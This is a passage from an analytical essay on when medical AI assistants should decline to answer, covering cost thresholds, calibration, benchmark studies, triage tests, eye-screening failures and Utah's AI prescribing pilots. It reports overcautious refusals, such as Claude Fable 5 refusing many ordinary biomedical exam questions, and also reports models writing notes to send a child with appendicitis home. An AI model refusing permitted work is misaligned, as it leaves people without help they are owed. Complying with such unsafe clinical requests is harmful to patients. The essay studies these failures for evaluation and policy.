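With these numbers, the assistant should decline whenever *p* is above 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratio matters, so 500 and 20 would give the same threshold. Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. Pauker and Kassirer published a "threshold approach" to clinical decisions in 1980, and Biswas's formula for when to treat people with an intermediate result follows the same logic.

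The harm from declining depends on what the person does next. Suppose finding a doctor or pharmacist counts as 1 unit of harm, and going without any answer counts as 20. If 5% of people never get an answer elsewhere, declining causes 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units of harm on average, the figure used above. The table shows how this changes when fewer people get an answer elsewhere or the case is urgent, with a wrong answer still counted as 50 units.

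| Situation | Cost of declining | Decline if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% never get an answer | 2 | 4% |
| 20% never get an answer | 5 | 10% |
| 50% never get an answer | 11 | 22% |
| 5% never get an answer, and the delay does everyone 10 units of harm | 12 | 24% |

The second row is realistic, because about one in five of the Boston patients whose first HIV screen was positive never got a final answer. If nobody follows up when an assistant declines, the assistant should take more risks with its answers, although better follow-up would be safer.

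The last row is an urgent case, where a wrong answer usually does more harm too. If that harm is 300 units, the threshold falls back to 12 ÷ 300, or 4%. Answering and declining then both risk serious harm. The assistant needs a safer option, such as sending someone with chest pain to the emergency department without trying to name the cause.

This rule applies only to abstention, since a policy refusal doesn't depend on the chance of error.

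### How a system estimates its chance of error

The simplest way to estimate *p* is to ask the model how confident it is, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, and to decline below a set score. This works if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In *KnowGuard*, Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that models often inflate their confidence in a first answer even when the evidence contradicts it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence was a poor guide, and one in which further training improved it. A threshold of 4% is especially demanding because the system has to tell answers that are 97% likely to be right from those that are 93% likely, and a five-point scale is too coarse for that.

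Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and decline if the replies disagree. This catches answers that depend on chance but can miss a mistake the model repeats every time, just as repeated measurements of creatine kinase can reveal random error but not a consistent one.

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one, and a larger set means more uncertainty. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to multiple-choice medical questions. One version works like this:

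1. The developer sets aside questions with known answers. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of each dataset.
2. For each of these questions, the developer notes the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model rated the right answer as unlikely.
3. The developer finds the score that 90% of these questions do not exceed. Say it is 0.85, so the right answer usually had a probability of at least 0.15.
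4. For a new question, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a rash a probability of 0.55 for eczema, 0.25 for psoriasis, 0.12 for ringworm and 0.08 for lupus, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. The system should decline or ask a question that would distinguish the two. If eczema had a probability of 0.90, it would be the only answer in the set, and the system could give it.

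The set will contain the right answer for at least 90% of new questions on average, if they resemble the ones the developer set aside. But fewer than 90% of the single-answer sets may be right. Out of 1,000 questions, about 100 sets may miss the right answer. If 600 sets contain one answer and all the misses are among them, about 17% of the answers the system gives are wrong. The two-graph ROC method has the same weakness.

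Conformal prediction also needs a complete list of possible answers, with a probability for each. Exam questions come with such a list, but a question about what to do for a rash usually doesn't. Some companies withhold the probabilities, as OpenAI does for its *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Machcha and colleagues therefore had to leave these models out of part of their study.

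Developers can also train a model to recognise its limits. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfiDx, which Zhou and colleagues trained to identify cases with too little clinical data for a firm diagnosis. CURA, a method developed at Washington University in St. Louis, trains models that predict patients' risks from clinical notes to assign more uncertainty to predictions that are likely to be wrong. Miller's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* reports that CURA improved calibration on five prediction tasks, and that the models remained as good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Before this training, their predictions had often shown almost no uncertainty. A hospital could let such a model sort the cases with low uncertainty and send the rest to a clinician.

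KnowGuard, a system built by Dang and colleagues, looks for missing evidence before deciding whether to give a diagnosis. A simulated patient starts by giving only an age, a sex and a main complaint. At each turn, KnowGuard searches a network of more than 100,000 medical relationships, taken from over 300 World Health Organization guidelines, for facts connected to what the patient has said. It ranks these facts by relevance, and the model then either asks another question or gives a diagnosis. In tests on 3,061 cases, KnowGuard improved accuracy by 3.93% over the best earlier method and needed 7.27 fewer turns on average, so its questions were more useful. However, the simulated patients always answered truthfully from a complete record, and a real patient may not know the answer.

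### Models that answer when they should decline

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and several from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The main measure was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, which corresponds to a test's sensitivity. Recall was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

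Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with versions without that training. These models sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and was 88% accurate on a sample labelled by people. Its errors are too few to explain a recall near zero.

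In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same reluctance to decline in medical multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, and 15 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In one experiment, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". On difficult real cases from the journal *JAMA*, GPT-4o chose this option about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. GPT-5.2 declined less often when the option was worded differently, in 25% of cases for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance".

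Guo and colleagues then offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above". They expected models to use the new option when unsure and to choose the other options less often, but only 4 of the 17 models did so. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases, and it gave wrong answers slightly more often on the *JAMA* cases.

"None of the above" was always correct in this experiment, so a model that could rule out the other options had no reason to say "I don't know", and low use of that option isn't a fault in itself. The bigger problem is that, across the three datasets, the models chose a wrong answer 52% to 71% of the time on average, although they could have chosen "None of the above" or "I don't know" instead.

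Machcha and colleagues made questions unanswerable in a different way, by having a model remove details needed for the answer. Human annotators thought that abstention was appropriate in 78% of the altered cases they reviewed. The tested model abstained in only 13% of those appropriate cases (its recall), and the annotators agreed with 71% of its abstentions (its precision). Machcha and colleagues' conclusion that the model rarely abstained unnecessarily seems too generous, because abstaining at random would have given a precision of about 78%. The sample was probably also very small, since the exact percentages match those of 49 cases in which the model abstained 7 times, 5 of them appropriately.

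Open-ended questions are closer to real use. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five models 861 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations that OpenAI published. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. On average, they gave an inappropriate answer to 30% of the questions. The type of question made a large difference:

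| Type of question | Mistake | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, no obvious danger | Answered too soon | 81% |
| Details missing, signs of urgency | Answered too soon | 19% |
| Enough details | Asked for more or referred needlessly | 3.5% |

This pattern is partly sensible under the cost rule, because a premature answer does less harm when the problem is minor. The 81% also includes some fairly useful replies. When one patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up. That reply met very few of the doctors' criteria, but many patients would probably prefer it to a bare request for more information. But a problem may seem minor only because the patient has left out the worrying part.

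Handler and colleagues tested models with 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers, and the models complied with 78% of them. One was a request for notes to send a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

Instructing models to abstain, ask or refer when appropriate reduced inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 percentage points on the ordinary questions and by 9 to 20 on the provocative ones. Needless questions and referrals stayed at 3.5%. On exam questions, though, Grok 3 became less accurate when a correct answer was available, so an instruction that makes one model safer can make another too cautious.

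*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of general knowledge with results for some newer models, penalises wrong guesses, so a model can gain by declining. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 nevertheless had the highest accuracy, with 68% of answers correct. How cautious a model should be on such a test depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of error is below 50%, but a 50% risk of error is far too high for most medical questions.

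### Triage, where the assistant has to say who should take over

An assistant that gives *triage* advice tells people how soon they need care, if at all. It can do this well even when it declines to diagnose, but if it underestimates the urgency, people may reach the right clinician too late.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had set the correct level for each case.

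Among cases with only one correct urgency level, ChatGPT Health did best with moderately urgent ones. It rated 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 replies) as less urgent than they were, and 65% of non-urgent cases (83 of 128) as more urgent. The 52% figure, which attracted much attention, comes from four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with stroke, meningitis and two other classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health did not underrate the urgency in any of 128 replies. The study therefore shows a weakness with illnesses that are still getting worse, rather than a general failure rate for emergencies.

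The results for suicidal thoughts are harder to explain away. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a crisis line. When a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies, but it appeared in none when the same description also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. Only four of the 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts triggered the banner.

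In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing models to choose between four letters distorted the triage results. They gave five models their own version of the asthma case 25 times with letter answers and 25 times with free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to reply with a letter, but always recommended emergency care in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 letter answers and in all 25 free-text answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

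However, the effect reversed when they used Ramaswamy and colleagues' original descriptions with six models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of replies in the original format and in 50% when they answered freely. The free replies that underestimated it all recommended same-day care, which counted as too slow. 60% of the free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. That can be reasonable advice in a conversation, where the patient can write back, but it can't earn credit in a test with a single reply.

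Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the answer format can change a failure rate so much that a single rate is hard to trust. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region, so they haven't shown that the format caused its original errors.

Two other studies suggest that AI assistants rarely decline outright in triage and more often underestimate the urgency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 gave no explicit recommendation in only 1% to 4% of replies. They underestimated the urgency in 5%, 9% and 13% of replies respectively, and in 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk cases. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao gave no recommendation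 in 2% to 6% of replies but underestimated the urgency in 10% to 22%.

### Needless declines

Declining needlessly is as much an error as answering too soon, but most models seem to do it much less often. *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, counted explicit refusals that gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of 3,600 open-ended medical questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions with false or missing evidence. A search of 1,600 replies found no refusals, although some of the questions were potentially dangerous.

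Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an exception. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave it eight sets of medical questions. In six of the sets, it refused between 8% and 99.4% of the questions. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. The table gives the results for the four text sets. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers, so it resembles a laboratory test's yield.

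| Questions | Coverage of Fable 5 | Correct, of those it answered | Correct, of all | GPT-5, correct of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 82.6% | 96.6% | 79.7% | 96.0% |
| Research abstracts | 80.0% | 81.3% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Specialist exams | 87.6% | 66.1% | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Rare diseases | 0.6% | Too few answers | 0.4% | 27.7% |

Fable 5 looks excellent in the third column, but in the fourth it looks worse than GPT-5 on three of the four sets. Readers need both coverage and accuracy to judge the system, as they do with a bladder scan or a carrier test.

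Most of the refused exam questions were not hard. At least 179 of the 222 were questions that the other three models all answered correctly. If Fable 5 had answered all 222 with its usual error rate of 3.4%, it would have made seven or eight mistakes. Using the illustrative values of 50 units of harm for a mistake and 2 for a refusal, those mistakes would have done about 380 units of harm, compared with 444 for the refusals. Answering would therefore have been slightly better even if each refusal did only 2 units of harm, and much better if some of the people asking had found no other source.

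The refusals followed subject matter rather than difficulty. On the licensing exam, 92% were in the part on basic science, such as physiology and pharmacology. On rare diseases, Fable 5 refused almost every case of inherited metabolic disease but answered more cases of autoimmune disease in adults. It was still unpredictable, answering two cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and refusing a third. Wording the rare-disease questions more neutrally got Fable 5 to answer only 9% of the cases it had refused.

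These look like policy refusals. Anthropic uses a filter meant to block biological and chemical information with dangerous uses. Anthropic says an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked questions instead, which is something like a reflex test. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this in the 1,945 refusals they recorded. They used the API and asked each question once, so people who use Anthropic's own app may have had a different experience. Later versions may also behave differently. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Claude Fable 5.1 "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model can answer instead during its tests.

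Needless declines don't affect everyone equally. In HealMed, GPT-4o refused none of the 400 questions in English, but six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2%) in Zulu. These numbers are small, and newer models refused almost nothing in either language. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about their patients. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about diseases such as Alzheimer's.

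A low refusal rate can still matter if the people refused are already in distress. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of users and mental health professionals, warns that refusals can make distress worse and discourage people from seeking care. Evidence about differences in refusal rates between demographic groups is much weaker. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B to answer an abortion survey as 627 invented people. It refused for 8% of those described as white and 75% of those in the racial category "Other". No real patient was asking for help, so the result is a reason to check health assistants for such differences, rather than evidence that they exist.

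All these rates probably miss many of the declines that people encounter. HealMed counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained nothing useful, so a paragraph of general facts about moles followed by "see a doctor" would count as an answer. The man with the brown patch on his shin would still not know whether it was dangerous. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor in 65% of the non-urgent cases, which has a similar effect because people who could have stayed at home make appointments.

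### Should tests reward "I don't know"?

In May 2026, Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether AI can say "I don't know". Monnerat, in *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, summarises the case for treating abstention as part of safety. On this view, hospitals should test whether a model detects missing data, conflicting evidence, questions outside its scope and its own low confidence, and decide who reviews the cases it flags and how quickly. CancerConnect's summary adds that health systems could compare how often a model expresses uncertainty with its accuracy and with patient outcomes. KevinMD's *why the safest medical ai knows when not to answer* (2026) notes that exams usually count a refusal as a wrong answer.

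The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, while another answers 80, gets 78 right and declines the other 20. The first has the better exam score, 90 to 78. But if the penalty is 50 points for each mistake and 2 for each decline, the first model loses 500 points for its ten mistakes, while the second loses 140 for its two mistakes and 20 declines.

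However, this scoring can favor a useless model. A model that declined all 100 questions would receive a penalty of 200 units and also beat the first model. If the penalty for each decline were 5 units, because people often found no help elsewhere, it would do no better than the first model. A test that rewards abstention must therefore include plenty of questions that the model should answer and a realistic penalty for declining them. Otherwise, developers can raise their scores by making their models decline more often, just as a company can improve a diagnostic test's accuracy by widening its indeterminate zone.

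A more basic objection is that multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how models behave in conversation, a limit that Guo and colleagues and Machcha and colleagues both acknowledge. An exam question offers a few fixed answers, and the model can't ask for missing details, which is often the best response in a conversation. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, argues that health assistants need to get much better at asking, because patients may not realise which facts are relevant.

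The objection is right that a model that chooses a wrong answer in half of the cases without a correct option won't necessarily mislead half of its users. But Handler and colleagues found premature answers to open-ended questions too, so the exam format can't fully explain the problem. The open-ended tests are also weak because a language model usually judges whether each reply was appropriate. A better test would let the assistant ask questions over several turns and have clinicians judge a sample of the outcomes, including the harm from needless declines.

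### No single validated zone

Even a better test couldn't give an open-ended assistant the kind of indeterminate zone a laboratory test has. A laboratory test measures one thing in a specified kind of specimen, so its manufacturer can validate a single pair of cut-offs. People can ask an assistant about anything from a rash to a dose of insulin, in any words, and the harm a wrong answer could do depends on the question. A single confidence threshold would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

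The estimate of confidence doesn't transfer well between tasks either. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to reason step by step, adding "I don't know" increased its wrong answers by 7% on licensing-exam questions and reduced them by 6% on the *JAMA* cases. Without step-by-step reasoning, wrong answers instead fell by 2% on the exam and rose by 3% on the *JAMA* cases. A developer who validated a threshold on one set of questions could easily make the model worse on the other. Differences that should be irrelevant can matter too, as when normal laboratory results made the crisis banner disappear.

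A developer could still validate a zone for a narrow task, such as calculating a child's dose of a common painkiller. It could list the facts the assistant needs, including weight and age, and measure how often the assistant gives a wrong dose or declines when it has all of them. CURA's five prediction tasks are similarly narrow. But an assistant would need many such zones and a reliable way to recognise which one a question belongs to, and most questions would probably fit none of them. The developer would also have to repeat the validation whenever it changed the model, much as a laboratory has to establish the accuracy of a test it has modified.

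## How do regulated medical AI products handle cases they cannot decide?

Regulators have approved terms for what happens when some single-purpose medical AI products can't do their job. Software that screens eye photographs comes with an instruction for failed readings. In Utah, AI systems that prescribe drugs must pass certain cases to a physician. Such rules mostly don't cover general health assistants.

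### Eye photographs that the software can't grade

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, is best treated early. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take two photographs of each eye, and the software returns one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient quality.

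The third output is an uninterpretable result, and it comes with a reason. Before the software looks for disease, a separate algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and tells the operator which kind of problem it found. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. They followed a fixed sequence:

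1. Take the photographs and submit them, up to three times.
2. If the quality is still too low, widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times.
3. If that fails too, record "insufficient quality" as the final result.

The first attempt was enough for 64.7% of participants, and a second or third attempt was enough for another 11.7%. The remaining 23.6% needed the drops, and most of them then succeeded on the first attempt. Changing the conditions therefore produced usable readings for more participants than repeating the photographs did.

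Of the 852 participants whose eyes experts had also graded, 819 (96.1%) got a result and 33 did not. The FDA's summary of the evidence, reprinted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the number of failures as 33 in one passage and 38 in another, but only 33 fits the other counts.

Ten of the 33 people with failed readings had the disease. Failed readings therefore occurred in 10 of 208 people with the disease (4.8%) and 23 of 644 without it (3.6%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. With so few failures, the true ratio could easily be 1, which would make a failed reading uninformative. Even so, about 30% of the people with a failed reading had the disease, compared with 4% of those with a negative one, so a clinic that treated the two alike would send many people home with untreated damage.

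Under the product's instructions, a patient with no result should "always be immediately retested or referred to an eye care provider". If the reading fails even after eye drops, the instructions warn that the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract, and should see an eye specialist.

The warning about cataracts fits the trial data. The researchers couldn't fully analyse 73 participants, 33 because the reading failed and 40 because they lacked a complete expert grading. Of these 73, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the other participants. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. Age, cataracts or conditions at particular clinics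 might explain it. Whatever the cause, patients with failed readings need another appointment, so a group with more failures would bear more of that burden.

The trial left the failed readings out of its accuracy figures. The same counts show what difference this made:

| Treatment of the 33 failed readings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Counted as positive | 88.0% | 86.3% |
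| Counted as errors | 83.2% | 86.3% |

The second row is the most useful for a clinic that follows the instructions, because patients with a positive result and patients with a persistent failure both go to a specialist. The sensitivity in the third row is below the trial's 85% goal. Abràmoff and colleagues published a worst-case analysis, with a sensitivity of 80.7%, but it covered the 40 people who lacked an expert grading, not the photographs that the software rejected.

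Failures can be much more common outside a trial. In Thai clinics, a similar system from Google rejected 21% of 1,838 images in its first six months (Beede et al., 2020). Nurses often worked in rooms that were too bright for good photographs, and patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere. The 21% counts images, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4% of patients in the American trial. The failure rate also depends on the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* tested a later version of the American system with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. A clinic that buys such a camera can't assume that 96% of its patients will get a result.

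The FDA's conditions for this type of software cover its design, testing, training materials and labelling. The label must warn that advising patients to get follow-up care is critical. But the conditions don't require anyone to check that a patient with a failed reading reached a specialist. Similarly, the mammography rules set no deadline after a radiologist asks for more images.

### What Utah lets an AI prescribe

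The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, if the agency that regulates the field agrees (*Frequently Asked Questions*). State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names four pilots: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

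Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and covers only prescription renewals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has prescribed it before. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

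Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes further because the AI can write a first prescription for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It is therefore not allowed to decide treatment for a patient whose acne needs tablets.

Both pilots loosen physician review in stages:

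| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| After that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

These are small numbers of patients for detecting rare mistakes. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after 100 patients it could be 3%. The second stage lowers these limits to about 0.2% for Doctronic and 0.6% for Nolla if physicians still find none, but at that stage a patient may already have the drug when the physician notices an error. Doctronic's agreement also lists what the company must measure at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score it must reach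 before physician review is relaxed.

### When the AI must pass a renewal to a physician

Patients using Doctronic first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks a national prescription network for a newer prescription and asks about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It must pass the case to a physician if the records show a different dose, information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Medical Economics (2026) also lists concerning symptoms and possible drug interactions as triggers. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can also send it to one.

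This is a real *hand-over*. A person or service accepts the declined case along with its details, so the patient doesn't have to find a doctor and start again.

But under the agreement, if the AI can't identify the patient or read the label at the start, it will "politely" tell the person that it can't help and give an email address for technical support, even if they are about to run out of blood pressure pills. The cause may be just a blurred photograph, and in eye screening a failed image leads to a retest or a specialist. The agreement could require the company to offer these patients a physician too, since it already has physicians available for the others.

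The triggers also depend on the system detecting a problem. The American College of Physicians objects that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a request can reveal that a patient's condition is getting worse. If a patient doesn't mention new breathlessness, the system may not set off any trigger. Medical Economics reports that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring. Yet the pilot's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and spironolactone, a heart drug, and doctors usually monitor both with blood tests. The AI has to ask whether patients taking these drugs have had the tests, and a patient's wrong answer could lead to a renewal that a physician would have delayed.

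In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for suspending the pilot. The state kept it running and defended it in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit yet.

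### How often Doctronic hands over

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. TechTarget reports that it escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one physician found the decision appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

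Out of 100 requests, the AI handed over 28, about 19 for good reason and 9 needlessly. It made recommendations for the other 72, and about 2 of those satisfied neither physician. The needless hand-overs are a small drawback as long as a physician takes each one, because the patient still gets a decision.

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments on a small sample, and the state has started an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Whether that is safe depends on how well the AI can tell the 9 needless hand-overs from the 19 justified ones. If it simply becomes more willing to approve, it will also approve some of the 19 cases it was right to hand over.

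Seven months after the launch, a physician was still approving every renewal in advance, so these results describe the AI under physician supervision. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. A 10% sample would miss most of the mistakes that the second stage is supposed to reveal.

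The agreement's reporting requirement may be its most useful feature for other health assistants. Each month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. These figures let the state see coverage and the quality of the declines. They don't show whether patients whose requests the AI denied eventually got their medicine, and the agreement doesn't specify whether a failed identity check counts as a denial.

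### Which health assistants count as medical devices?

US law classifies software as a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do. Software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a device, but in 2016 Congress made several exceptions. Two of them matter for health assistants:

- *Decision support* for health professionals is exempt if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and the software doesn't analyse medical images. The exemption doesn't extend to software that advises patients.
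- *Wellness* software is exempt if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease.

The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026, but these basic limits are in the statute. IDx-DR can't use either exemption because it analyses images and diagnoses a disease.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. An app sold to judge whether skin patches are dangerous is a device. If the man with the brown patch on his shin sends a photograph of it to a general assistant instead, the company can argue that it never intended the assistant for diagnosis. This gives companies a legal reason to add disclaimers and perhaps to make their assistants decline to answer. The argument is weaker if the company advertises the assistant for such questions or builds a special service around them.

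In the European Union, too, how software is regulated depends on what its maker intends it to do. Under Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that an outside body must assess before sale. The EU's AI Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk and requires automatic logs and human oversight, among other safeguards. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these requirements from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. For an ordinary chatbot, the provider's main duty to users under the Act is much lighter, which is to make sure, from August 2026, that they know they are dealing with an AI.

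None of these laws specifically requires a general-purpose health chatbot to decline a question, to record that it declined, or to find out what happened next. Even the logging duty for high-risk devices is meant for tracing how the system operated, so a log might include declines without anyone having to count them.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of *companion chatbots*, which people use for something like a social relationship, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include referral to a crisis service, and from July 2027 operators must report each year how many such referrals they made. A general assistant may or may not count as a companion chatbot, and a question about chest pain or an insulin dose doesn't trigger the duty to refer.

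### What developers promise

Companies describe what their assistants are for in more detail than what happens when the assistants decline to answer. At launch, OpenAI said ChatGPT Health was meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Its October 2025 usage policy barred people from using its products for tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. After press reports that ChatGPT would stop giving health advice, the company's head of health AI replied that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed. The policy therefore sets out what customers may do with the product, but it is a poor guide to which questions the product will decline.

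Anthropic's usage policy, as updated in 2025, requires a company that uses Claude to give consumers medical guidance to have a qualified professional review that guidance before it reaches them and to disclose the use of AI. Wellness advice is exempt. The rule resembles the first stage of the Utah pilots, but it covers only what a business sends to its customers, so a person who asks Claude directly gets no such review.

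Doctronic also has a general assistant, so the comparison can stay within one company. People can describe their symptoms to it for free and, by default, anonymously, then choose a $39 video visit with a physician. Doctronic said in its proposal to Utah that the assistant had handled more than 14 million chats. To show that the assistant is reliable, the company cites a study of 500 urgent care visits, in which its first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. This match rate measures the answers the assistant gave but doesn't show how often it should have declined to give one.

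Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers only prescription renewals and explicitly excludes everything else on the company's website. If the renewal system won't approve someone's blood pressure pills, a physician takes the case and the company reports the denial to the state. If the same person asks the free assistant about dizziness and it can't help, the agreement doesn't require a physician to take the case or the company to report it. The person can pay for a video visit, but no one has to check whether they do.

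### Can a rule apply to the decline itself?

There is a serious argument for treating narrow and open-ended products differently. The FDA could evaluate IDx-DR because the product has three outputs, one approved camera and a defined group of patients, and Utah could list 192 drugs. A general assistant has no such list, so a regulator can't specify in advance which questions it must decline or test whether it declines the right ones. If companies with hundreds of millions of users had to provide a physician for every declined question, they would need far more physicians than they could hire, and they might block health questions altogether or make the assistant answer when it shouldn't.

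A rule can apply to the decline itself. A regulator can require a company to record when and why its assistant declines a question, and to give the person a suitable next step, without knowing the right answer. Laboratory law already works this way. CLIA's duty to describe an unacceptable specimen is the same for thousands of different tests, and the EU requires makers of home tests to tell users what to do after an indeterminate result, whatever the test measures. Utah's monthly count of denials would make as much sense for a product with a thousand functions.

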